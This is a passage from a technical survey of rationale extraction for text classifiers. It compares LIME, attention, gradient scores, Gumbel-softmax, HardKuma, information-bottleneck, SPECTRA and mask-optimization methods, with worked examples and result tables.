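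Gradient scores require a differentiable classifier but no attention layer or further training. However, they describe the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, and deleting a word is a large change.

### LIME

LIME tests larger changes directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier, including one whose internal workings are hidden. The program deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit minimizes

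$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the altered text $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original text $x$. The linear model may use at most $K$ words. Since finding the best $K$ words exactly is impractical, the program first picks them with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares. These coefficients are the scores.

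To see how the linear model is fitted, suppose a classifier returns 0.92 when a text contains both "superb" and "moving", 0.84 with only "superb", 0.70 with only "moving", and 0.50 with neither. If all four versions count equally, the coefficient for "superb" is its average effect, 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28, and the coefficient for "moving" is 0.81 − 0.67 = 0.14. The linear model then misses each of the four probabilities by 0.03, because the two words together add less than the sum of their separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation even for versions close to the original text, but the user can get some warning from the size of the errors.

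The coefficients keep their signs, so LIME separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Its drawback is computing time. With 5,000 altered texts, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while a large image network took about ten minutes per prediction. The random deletions also introduce uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

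Token scores can show that a classifier relies on the wrong words, even without gold rationales. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

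### The three scores on one classifier

DeYoung and colleagues computed all three kinds of score on the same trained classifiers, with additive attention over the states of a recurrent network. Their results for the movie reviews use the version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that averages over several cuts:

| Scores | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
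|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On these reviews, attention agreed best with the human rationales, and LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. The pattern is fairly general. Attention had the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, while gradients and LIME both scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven. An experimenter without gold rationales could compute only the faithfulness scores in the last two columns. Those scores would favor LIME on these reviews, even though its agreement with human annotators was barely better than chance.

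### From weights to a highlight

None of these scores is yet a rationale. A program still has to decide which tokens to show, and for the six-token text the common rules give different answers:

| Rule | Highlight | Share of weight shown |
|---|---|---|
| Top two tokens | superb, moving | 83% |
| Top three tokens | acting, superb, moving | 91% |
| Best unbroken span of three | superb and moving | 86% |
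| Fewest tokens holding 90% of the weight | acting, superb, moving | 91% |

Top-$k$ selects tokens regardless of their position. The best-span rule adds up the weights in every span of the chosen length and keeps the span with the highest total. This span is easier to read but can include filler such as "and". The rule can also produce ties. With a length of two, "is superb" and "superb and" have the same total weight.

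A rule based on the share of total weight keeps more tokens when the weight is spread more evenly. If all six tokens had equal weights, the rule would keep five to reach 80%, and a reader would see that the model had not singled any out. The top-two rule would show two arbitrary words as though they mattered. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* instead compares human rationales with the tokens above the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of attention. In a report of 1,000 tokens, those cuts would keep about 100, 50 and 20.

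A program can also apply a cutoff to each text separately or once across a whole dataset. A dataset-wide cutoff gives longer rationales to texts with more high-scoring tokens. Jain and colleagues tried both and found they performed about equally well.

When the highlight shows only "superb" and "moving", the hidden words hold 17% of the weight, but they may contribute a different share of the prediction. With the votes used earlier, they contribute only 0.04 of the total of 1.59, or about 3%. If "is" had a vote of −10, however, its weight of 0.03 would take 0.30 off the total, nearly as much as "moving" adds. The hidden share of weight therefore does not limit how much the hidden words can influence the prediction.

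### The argument without gold rationales

The case for soft selection when nobody has marked rationales can be set out as follows:

1. Class labels are enough to train the model.
2. The gradients are exact and require no sampling of masks.
3. The classifier keeps the whole text.
4. A user can choose or change the cut-off after training.
5. A program can take scores from a classifier that already exists.
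6. Therefore, without gold rationales, soft selection is the better choice.

All five premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They concern how convenient the model is to train and use, not whether it highlights good words. The argument also needs the premise that weights obtained in this way pick out words at least as good as those a hard selector would choose, which only evidence can establish.

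An attention classifier can be trained with class labels alone, because its loss uses no other annotation. This gives soft selection no advantage over hard selection, since the hard selector of Lei and colleagues also learns without gold rationales.

Soft selection guarantees exact gradients when the weights come from a deterministic formula such as additive attention. This is a real difference from hard selection, but whether it leads to better rationales is an empirical question. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* offers encouraging evidence. It describes a single differentiable model that classifies texts and scores tokens, trains stably, and reaches state-of-the-art agreement with human annotations without training on any. However, exact gradients do not make the loss convex, so training can still settle on a poor solution.

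An attention classifier keeps the whole text because it removes no tokens. This may make it more accurate than a hard selector, but the gain has to be measured, since a hard selector can come close to the accuracy of a full-text model. The attention classifier also loses the hard selector's guarantee that the label was predicted without the excluded tokens.

The adjustable cut-off is perhaps the most practical advantage of soft selection. Highlighting three tokens instead of two does not change an attention classifier's prediction. A hard selector's rationale length depends on penalties set before training, and lowering its threshold afterwards would give the predictor longer selections than it was trained on. An adjustable cut-off does not, however, solve the problem of choosing a length without gold rationales.

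Finally, existing classifiers can provide soft scores. Attention scores require an attention layer, gradient scores require a differentiable model, and LIME requires only the ability to run the classifier many times. This is a strong reason to use soft scores when a company cannot replace its classifier. Using them does not require the final predictor to read the whole text, since FRESH uses such scores for hard selection.

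Researchers can test the unstated assumption about the quality of the words by training a model without human rationales and then comparing its token weights with human annotations kept for evaluation.

### A soft mask for several targets

Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, ran such a test on reviews with several ratings. They argue for a soft mask using the example of a hotel review that describes a room as large, clean and close to the beach. The word "room" is relevant to the ratings for room, cleanliness and location. A hard selector that explains one rating at a time needs a separate model for each.

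The Multi-Target Masker (MTM) gives each word a probability for every rating and one more for "irrelevant". "Room" might receive 0.4 for room, 0.3 for cleanliness, 0.2 for location and 0.1 for irrelevant. Because these probabilities sum to one for each word, rather than across the text as attention weights do, every word in a long passage about location can score highly for location. For each rating, the model multiplies every word's vector by its probability for that rating, then passes the results through a shared convolutional network to a classifier for that rating. Unlike attention over contextual states, this weighting happens before the network mixes neighboring words.

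MTM fits the premises of the general argument less well than its soft mask suggests. During training, it samples from each word's distribution using the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which passes an approximate gradient back through a random draw. One penalty pushes the expected share of selected words towards a preset value, 15% for beer reviews and 10% for hotels, and another discourages switches between ratings from one word to the next. With these penalties, MTM made 3 switches in one beer review, while an attention model trained without them made 56. The final highlight is also hard, because it assigns each word to its most probable category. "Room" would therefore appear only in the rationale for the room rating, and the ambiguity that motivated the soft mask would remain only in the probabilities.

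The beer experiment used the same annotated reviews and the same measure of precision as Lei and colleagues, whose figures for hard selection and single-aspect attention serve as the comparison:

| Method | Smell | Palate | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTM | 96.6% | 81.7% | 96.7% |
| Hard selection, one model per aspect | 95.1% | 80.2% | 96.3% |
| Attention, one model per aspect | 88.4% | 65.3% | 80.6% |
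| Sparse attention, all aspects together | 87.0% | 42.8% | 74.5% |
| Attention, all aspects together | 51.3% | 32.9% | 44.9% |

MTM beat the hard selector by an average of only 1.1 points, and the hard selector beat every ordinary attention model. The result is therefore weak evidence for soft selection in general.

More impressively, MTM trained on all 1.6 million beer reviews, whose ratings had an average correlation of 71.8%. The hard selector and the single-aspect attention model were given easier, filtered reviews, and Antognini and colleagues report that both did significantly worse on the original data. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the soft mask, because MTM also learns all the ratings together. Handling several targets evidently does not require a soft mask, since *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) later explained several aspects at once with hard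 deletion and reported state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks without training on rationales.

In classification, MTM scored a macro F1 (the average over the ratings) of 89.9 on hotel reviews, compared with 87.5 for the hard selector. A plain network that produces no explanations scored 90.3, and the two aspect-wise attention models scored 90.2. When Antognini and colleagues fed MTM's masks to the plain network as extra input, its score rose to 90.8, so the masks contained useful information.

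### Soft attention on long texts

Longer documents are a harder test for soft attention because one class label has to supervise hundreds of token weights. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of soft attention on document labels and tested them against token annotations. Their data included Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, which averaged 686 words and had 8% of the text marked as evidence. They also used two collections of essays by learners of English, in which the marked tokens were grammatical errors.

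All three versions first give each token a score between 0 and 1, $\tilde a_t$, by applying the logistic function to its logit. They then normalize the scores into weights:

$$a_t = \frac{\tilde a_t^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j \tilde a_j^{\,\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. The document's class depends on the weighted average of the token states, and the highlight consists of all tokens with a score above 0.5.

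Weighted soft attention adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls the lowest score in the document towards 0, and the other pulls the highest towards the document's label, which is 1 or 0. They act on only two tokens at a time, and Bujel and colleagues found that on average 5% of tokens received this signal during training. The classification loss cannot make up for this, because halving every score, for example from 0.9 to 0.45, leaves the normalized weights and therefore that loss unchanged.

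On long documents, most scores ended up close to 1. In one sentence from a negative review, 12 of the 13 tokens scored at least 0.99, even though the task was to find positive evidence and there was none.

Ranked soft attention adds a term that covers every token: it pulls the top $k$% of scores towards the label and the rest towards 0. Compositional soft attention uses the same ranking, but runs the language model RoBERTa on each sentence separately and combines the tokens only afterwards. The other two versions use Longformer, a model built for long inputs. For comparison, Bujel and colleagues also cut Longformer's own attention to its top tokens. These are the results for finding positive evidence in film reviews, in percent:

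| Method | Document F1 | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 3.7 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Longformer's own attention, top tokens | 94.4 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Weighted soft attention | 93.4 | 3.6 | 92.4 | 6.9 |
| Ranked soft attention | 92.6 | 10.8 | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| Compositional soft attention | 91.9 | 17.7 | 45.9 | 25.5 |

Longformer's own attention was hardly better than chance, although the classifier was the most accurate of the four. Accurate classification therefore doesn't indicate that the weights mark the right words. Weighted soft attention found 92% of the gold tokens by highlighting nearly everything. On the learners' essays, highlighting this way gave it the highest token F1 of all the methods, which is a reason to look at precision and recall separately.

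Even with the compositional version, about 82% of the highlighted tokens were false positives, meaning they were not in the gold rationales. Some of these may be real evidence, since the annotators of these reviews did not mark everything. Others clearly arose because the threshold was too low. In one sentence praising a Jet Li film, 32 of the 33 tokens scored above 0.5, although the gold tokens generally ranked above the rest. A higher threshold would have removed many of the errors without retraining, and this flexibility is an expected advantage of soft selection. But Bujel and colleagues could see that the threshold was too low because they had annotations.

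They also relied on annotations less obviously, by setting $k$ from the share of marked evidence in the data. Better highlights came with less accurate classification. On one of the essay collections, the compositional version had a document F1 of 81.3, compared with 89.3 for weighted soft attention.

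## Methods between hard and soft selection

Soft scores can cluster near 1, as Bujel and colleagues found, whereas a hard mask must either keep or exclude each token. However, REINFORCE gives the selector only a noisy gradient to learn from. Several methods try to combine a binary mask with a better gradient by allowing values between 0 and 1 in some part of training. They differ in how much of this softness remains when the model is in use, and therefore in whether excluded tokens are guaranteed to have no effect on the prediction.

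### The Gumbel-softmax

A program can make a random keep-or-drop decision by giving the token one logit for keeping it and another for dropping it, adding random noise to each, and picking the larger. If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, this keeps the token exactly as often as a Bernoulli draw would. The noise does not depend on the selector's parameters, so only the last step, picking the larger number, blocks backpropagation. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax. *Learn from A Rationalist* describes it as a standard component of recent hard selectors. For a token with logits $a_0$ (drop) and $a_1$ (keep), the mask value is

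$$m = \frac{\exp\big((a_1+g_1)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((a_0+g_0)/\tau\big)+\exp\big((a_1+g_1)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The same value is the logistic function of $(a_1-a_0+g_1-g_0)/\tau$, so it depends only on the gap between the two noisy logits.

Suppose that $a_1-a_0$ is 1 for the word "works", which corresponds to a 73% chance of keeping it. In one draw the noise lowers the gap to 0.5, and in another it lowers it to −0.5:

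| Temperature | Mask value, gap 0.5 | Mask value, gap −0.5 | Slope in both draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Lowering the temperature pushes the first value towards 1 and the second towards 0, with the direction depending only on the sign of the gap. The selector's gradient is proportional to the slope, which is the rate at which the mask value changes with the logit. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope is small in both draws, but it would reach 2.5 if the noise brought the gap close to zero. A low temperature therefore gives a nearly binary mask and an erratic gradient. At a temperature of 5, the slope never exceeds 0.05, so the gradient is steady, but the mask lets through about half of every word.

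The usual compromise is to start training at a high temperature and gradually lower it. *Learn from A Rationalist* lowers the temperature exponentially from 5 to 0.1, reaching about 0.7 halfway through training.

With the plain Gumbel-softmax, the mask stays soft throughout training and becomes hard only at test time, when the program rounds it or keeps only the top-scoring tokens. The predictor therefore trains on partly weighted words but has to classify from words at full weight.

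### Hard forwards, soft backwards

The straight-through estimator removes this mismatch. In the forward pass, the program rounds each mask value to 0 or 1, so the predictor receives only whole words. In the backward pass, the program treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 and passes the gradient to the soft value. *Learn from A Rationalist* combines this with the Gumbel-softmax, so its mask is hard during both training and use.

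In the earlier example, the selector keeps a token with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 if the token is kept and 0.8 if it is dropped. If the loss falls linearly as the mask value rises from 0 to 1, its slope is −0.6 at both ends. Multiplying this by 0.25, the slope of the logistic function at that probability, gives −0.15 whether the token is kept or dropped. This is the exact gradient, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline gave +0.10 for a kept token and −0.40 for a dropped one.

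Neural networks rarely respond linearly to their inputs, however. Including a tenth of the vector for "hardly" might raise the loss even though including the whole vector would lower it. After a draw that drops the word, the straight-through gradient would then make the selector even less likely to keep it. Bastings and colleagues class the estimator as biased, which means that, unlike with REINFORCE, averaging over more draws does not remove the error.

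The estimator also works without any random draws. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, used it on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model reads the numbered paragraphs that state the facts of a case and predicts which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants accused the state of violating. It selects whole paragraphs as the rationale. Each paragraph gets a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mask value

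$$z_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A paragraph with a score of 0.6 reaches the classifier unchanged, and one with a score of 0.4 is replaced by zeros. During backpropagation, the gradient bypasses the threshold and goes directly to $a_i$.

To control rationale length, Chalkidis and colleagues add the loss $|T - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i|$, the gap between a target share $T$ and the share of the $N$ paragraphs that the model selects. They set $T$ to 30%, roughly the share of paragraphs that the court's decisions cite. They call these paragraphs silver rationales because the judges did not mark them as explanations for a classifier. They also tried penalizing switches between selected and unselected paragraphs, as Lei and colleagues had done for words. This did not help, which makes sense because each paragraph can be understood alone.

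The model selected 31.7% of the paragraphs and reached an F1 of 69.5 using only those, compared with 73.7 for a version that masked nothing. It reached 58.8 using only the paragraphs it had rejected, far above the 30.8 of a random classifier, so the rejected text also contained plenty of evidence. Adding a loss that required the selected paragraphs to beat a random selection raised the F1 on the selected paragraphs to 70.5 and lowered the F1 on the rejected ones to 55.9.

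For 50 test cases, a lawyer with experience of the court marked the paragraphs that supported the accusations. The score was the share of a model's k highest-ranked paragraphs that the lawyer had also marked, where k is the number of paragraphs the lawyer marked in that case. The basic model averaged 51.9%, the version with the extra loss 53.6%, a model trained directly on the silver rationales 51.4%, and a random choice 35.1%. The standard deviations over five runs ranged from about 2 to 7 points, too large to rank the three trained models with confidence.

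The court-case model applies a binary mask to paragraphs, but only after two transformer layers have mixed information between them, so the vector for a selected paragraph may carry content from a rejected one. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks this way. The model therefore lacks the main benefit of hard selection, which is a guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected text.

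### HardKuma: stretching and clipping

Bastings and colleagues wanted exact zeros and ones without REINFORCE and without the bias of the straight-through estimator. They replaced the Bernoulli draw with a continuous variable that has a real chance of landing on exactly 0 or exactly 1. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector outputs both parameters for each token. Sampling a mask value then takes three steps:

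$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

Sampling from what Bastings and colleagues call HardKuma takes three steps. The first turns a uniform random number $u$ into a Kumaraswamy sample. The second stretches the sample's range to run from $l$, slightly below 0, to $r$, slightly above 1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

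The arithmetic is simplest when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, because $k$ is then just $u$. Stretching to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 gives $t = -0.1 + 1.2u$. A draw of $u = 0.05$ gives −0.04, which becomes 0. A draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 gives 1.04, which becomes 1. The value is exactly 0 whenever $u$ is at most 0.1/1.2, so

$$P(h=0) = \frac{0.1}{1.2} \approx 0.083, \qquad P(h=1) = 1-\frac{1.1}{1.2} \approx 0.083.$$

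The remaining 83% of draws fall between 0 and 1. The selector can change these probabilities through the shape parameters $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 0.5$, the chance of drawing exactly 0 rises to 16% and the chance of drawing exactly 1 rises to 21%. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the token is dropped completely in 78% of draws.

When $h$ falls between 0 and 1, ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient through all three steps to $a$ and $b$. When $h$ is clipped to 0 or 1, the last step has zero slope, so the prediction loss gives the selector no gradient for that token in that draw. This happens in one draw in six in the uniform case, and more often as the selector grows decisive. The length penalty still provides a gradient because it depends on the probabilities and not on the draw.

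That penalty is the expected number of tokens with a mask value other than zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(z_i = 0)\big).$$

For the 14-token review with every token in the uniform case, the expected number of nonzero values is 14 × 0.917, or about 12.8. The expected number of switches between zero and nonzero values has a similar formula and is about 2.

An exact expected length also makes it possible to aim for a chosen selection rate. Instead of fixing the weight of the penalty in advance, Bastings and colleagues adjust it during training through the objective

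$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\phi,\theta}\ -\mathcal{E}(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,(R(\phi) - r),$$

where $-\mathcal{E}$ is the expected prediction loss, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of selector and predictor, $R$ is the expected share of selected text and $r$ is the target. If the target is 13% and the selector is keeping 20%, $\lambda$ rises until longer rationales become too costly. If the selector keeps too little, $\lambda$ falls. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same scheme with Bernoulli masks, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

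On the beer reviews, HardKuma met the target lengths and was more precise than the paper's own Bernoulli model trained with REINFORCE. With the same share of words selected, precision rose from 94.8% to 98.1% for appearance, from 95.1% to 96.8% for smell and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate. The models were chosen by prediction loss on held-out reviews, without using the annotations. When classifying single sentences from film reviews into five sentiment classes, HardKuma was 45.8% accurate using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the Bernoulli model and 47.4% for a network that used the full text.

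At test time, HardKuma stops sampling and assigns each token its most likely outcome, which can be 0, 1 or a value in between. If a value in between is most likely, as in the uniform case, the token gets the mean of the underlying distribution, which is 0.5 in that case. The mask can therefore still contain fractions. A zero removes the word's vector before the predictor reads the input, so the predictor is still guaranteed not to read any excluded word. However, some selected words may be weighted more heavily than others, and a plain highlight would not show this.

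### A sparse prior for the mask

HardKuma controls the average length of a rationale. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, instead control how far each selection probability strays from a preset value. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. Here the compressed version is a subset of the text's sentences. Calculating the information directly is impractical, so they minimize a bound:

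$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term is the prediction loss when the predictor sees only the sentences of $x$ that the mask $m$ lets through. In the second, $p_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, and $\pi$ is the sparse prior, a fixed guess at how often a sentence belongs in the rationale. The KL divergence measures the distance between the two probabilities:

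$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = p \ln\frac{p}{\pi} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$, the penalty is zero for a sentence that the selector keeps with probability 0.2. It rises to 1.15 if the probability increases to 0.9, and to 0.09 if the probability falls to 0.05. Training therefore favors keeping a sentence with high probability only if this improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. Dropping a sentence with high probability is also penalized slightly, whereas an ordinary length penalty would not penalize dropping.

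The term alone would not guarantee a short rationale. If the prior $\pi$ were 1, a selector that kept every sentence of every text would match it perfectly, since its mask would contain no information about the text. The predictor would still read the whole text. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by keeping $\pi$ below 0.5.

Training uses a soft Gumbel-softmax mask, with values between 0 and 1. The printed formula adds a single noise term to the logarithm of $p_j$. With that formula, a sentence with a probability of 0.9 would get a mask value above one half in only 59% of draws, so a reimplementation should use two noise terms, as in the formula above. At inference, the program applies a fully hard mask, keeping the top share $\pi$ of sentences and masking the rest in every layer of the predictor.

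On five ERASER datasets, this objective beat a length penalty that applied only above the threshold $\pi$, both in classification and in agreement with human rationales. Film-review classification, for example, rose from 81.9 to 84.0 and IOU F1 from 34.4 to 39.6. Paranjape and colleagues then gave the selector gold rationales for a quarter of the training texts:

| Dataset | Full text, task F1 | No gold rationales, task F1 | 25% gold, task F1 | No gold, IOU F1 | 25% gold, IOU F1 |
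|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

They conclude that this modest amount of annotation closes the performance gap with a model that uses the full input. The table supports this for FEVER and MultiRC. Most of the gap remained on film reviews and medical articles. On BoolQ, the annotations nearly doubled IOU F1 but made the classifier slightly worse.

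The results reported without gold rationales still relied partly on annotation, because Paranjape and colleagues tuned their models on IOU F1, which requires gold rationales. They also suggest estimating $\pi$ from the length of human rationales where these exist. The learned masks kept an average of 22% of sentences on BoolQ, close to the prior of 20%, but 21% on FEVER, about twice the prior of 10%. Users do not see such mismatches when the model selects a fixed share of sentences at inference.

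### Sparse selection without sampling

The random draws described so far are meant to make the selector try different masks. A method can also produce exact zeros from a formula without randomness. The simplest is sparsemax, a relative of the softmax that subtracts a threshold from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the six-token text "The acting is superb and moving", with logits 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 2, softmax gives "superb" a weight of 0.61 and every other word a positive weight, while sparsemax gives "superb" a weight of 1 and the other words 0. If all the logits were half as large, sparsemax would give 0.75 to "superb" and 0.25 to "moving".

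The example also shows the weakness of sparsemax, since the length of the rationale depends on the scale of the logits and nobody sets it directly. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, add that control. Their selector scores the tokens, and an optimization layer then finds the mask that solves, in outline,

$$\max_{z \in [0,1]^n}\ \sum_t s_t z_t + \sum_t r_t\, z_t z_{t+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t z_t^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_t z_t \le B.$$

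The first sum rewards selecting tokens with high scores $s_t$, and the second rewards selecting adjacent tokens together. The budget $B$ limits the length of the rationale. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, which allows exact backpropagation through the layer.

If the reward for neighbors is zero, the solution is easy to compute by hand by subtracting the same amount from every logit and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. For the six-token text with a budget of 2, subtracting 1 gives "superb" and "moving" a mask value of 1 and every other token 0. If the logits are half as large, the amount subtracted is 0.25, and the mask values are 0.25 for "acting", 1 for "superb" and 0.75 for "moving". The total is still 2, but three tokens now have nonzero mask values. The budget therefore caps the sum of the mask and only indirectly limits the number of words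 selected.

SPECTRA is soft in that it uses these fractional values and hard in that its zeros completely remove words from the predictor's input. The argument for soft selection relied partly on soft methods having exact gradients. SPECTRA also has exact gradients and uses no sampling, even though its predictor does not receive the whole text.

Guerreiro and Martins trained sampling methods and deterministic ones on the same data, five times each with different random seeds. The first three columns give average classification F1, and the last two give token F1 against human annotations:

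| Method | Film sentences | IMDB reviews | Hotels | Beer, agreement | Hotels, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, top tokens | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gumbel-softmax, top tokens | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The deterministic methods were more accurate and more consistent. On IMDB reviews, REINFORCE scored from 0.72 to 0.88 depending on the seed, while SPECTRA stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. Adding a running-average baseline to REINFORCE did not reliably help. HardKuma was the only sampling method that did about as well as the deterministic ones.

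A deterministic method could still select rationales of unpredictable length. Fusedmax, a variant of sparsemax that pushes neighboring words towards equal weights, selected between 14% and 100% of the film sentences depending on the seed.

The comparison probably put REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax at somewhat of a disadvantage. Both tended to collapse into selecting everything or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins forced their rationales to a fixed length at test time, although the predictors had not been trained on rationales cut this way. They tuned HardKuma carefully and let it apply its own selection rule, and they report that doing so was critical to its performance. The human annotations also mark whole sentences, which favors methods that reward unbroken spans over sparsemax and the top-token rule.

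### Continuous masks on a classifier that reads everything

The methods so far train the predictor on the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, a method they first published in 2023, leave the predictor alone. They take a classifier trained on full texts and search for a separate mask for each text. With $x$ as the word vectors and $b$ as the vectors of padding tokens, which a model like BERT learns to ignore, a mask $\lambda$ produces two altered texts:

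$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,b, \qquad \tilde{x}^{c} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda b.$$

One method uses a mask to make two versions of the text. The first fades out everything the mask does not select, and the second fades out everything it does. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the classifier predicts the class with high confidence from the first version and low confidence from the second. One penalty keeps the mask small and another keeps it smooth. Removing the second version's term from the objective cut comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304, because the search then stopped at the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction.

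Smoothness comes from letting each word influence its neighbors. Word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of word $j$ is the logistic function of

$$\sum_i w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Suppose that "superb" in "acting is superb" has a weight of 3 and a width of 2, while the other words have weights of −1 and widths too small to affect their neighbors. "Superb" gets a mask value of 0.95. On their own, "is" and "acting" would each get 0.27, but the influence of "superb" raises them to 0.69 and 0.36. Highlights therefore tend to cover phrases rather than single words, which is closer to how people mark text.

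The method agreed better with human rationales than LIME did on the film reviews, with a token F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 and an IOU F1 of 0.163 against 0.076. But it needs hundreds of runs of the classifier, and a single review can take two to three minutes. Brinner and Zarrieß also turned the soft masks of all the methods they compared into highlights with a regression fitted to the lengths of human rationales, so both F1 scores depend on human rationales for making the highlights as well as for scoring them.

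Their next model, in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, avoids the search. One network reads the full text and outputs both the class probabilities and a mask for each class. During training, the program builds the two altered texts from the mask and runs them through the same network. The resulting losses improve only the masks. The network learns to classify only from full texts, so masking cannot make its predictions worse by removing evidence.

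The experiments used the film reviews and a second dataset of scientific abstracts about invasive species, which the model had to sort by the hypothesis they addressed:

| Method | Reviews, class F1 | Reviews, AUPRC | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Abstracts, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Hard selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.210 | 0.272 |
| Mask optimization | 0.965 | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.366 |
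| Single model | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.851 | 0.445 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.980 | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.557 |

The single model beat both alternatives on every measure in the table. Its selections matched the annotators' slightly better than the hard selector's did on the reviews and much better on the abstracts, where some texts belong to several classes and a separate mask for each class helps. The difference in comprehensiveness is harder to interpret, because a predictor trained on short selections may behave oddly when given nearly the whole text.

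Human rationales helped decide which version of the model to keep, but were not part of the training loss. After each pass through the training data, the program measured the model's agreement with human rationales on held-out texts and combined this with its classification performance. Someone without human rationales could not select a version this way and might end up with a worse model.

Both methods use a soft mask in training, and the classifier reads the whole text at inference. A cut-off can make the highlight hard, but the classifier still reads everything. The methods therefore belong with soft selection in terms of what the classifier reads, although they borrow their tests of a good rationale from the literature on hard selection.

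### Learning from a stronger selector

*Learn from A Rationalist* keeps hard selection and deals with a different weakness, which is that small networks are bad at finding rationales on their own. It first trains a large selector and predictor, the teacher, from class labels. A smaller pair, the student, then learns from the teacher's selections and predictions as well as from the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\Big[\lambda_R \sum_l \mathrm{KL}\big(S^{T}_l \,\|\, S^{S}_l\big) + \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(Y^{T} \,\|\, Y^{S}\big)\Big].$$

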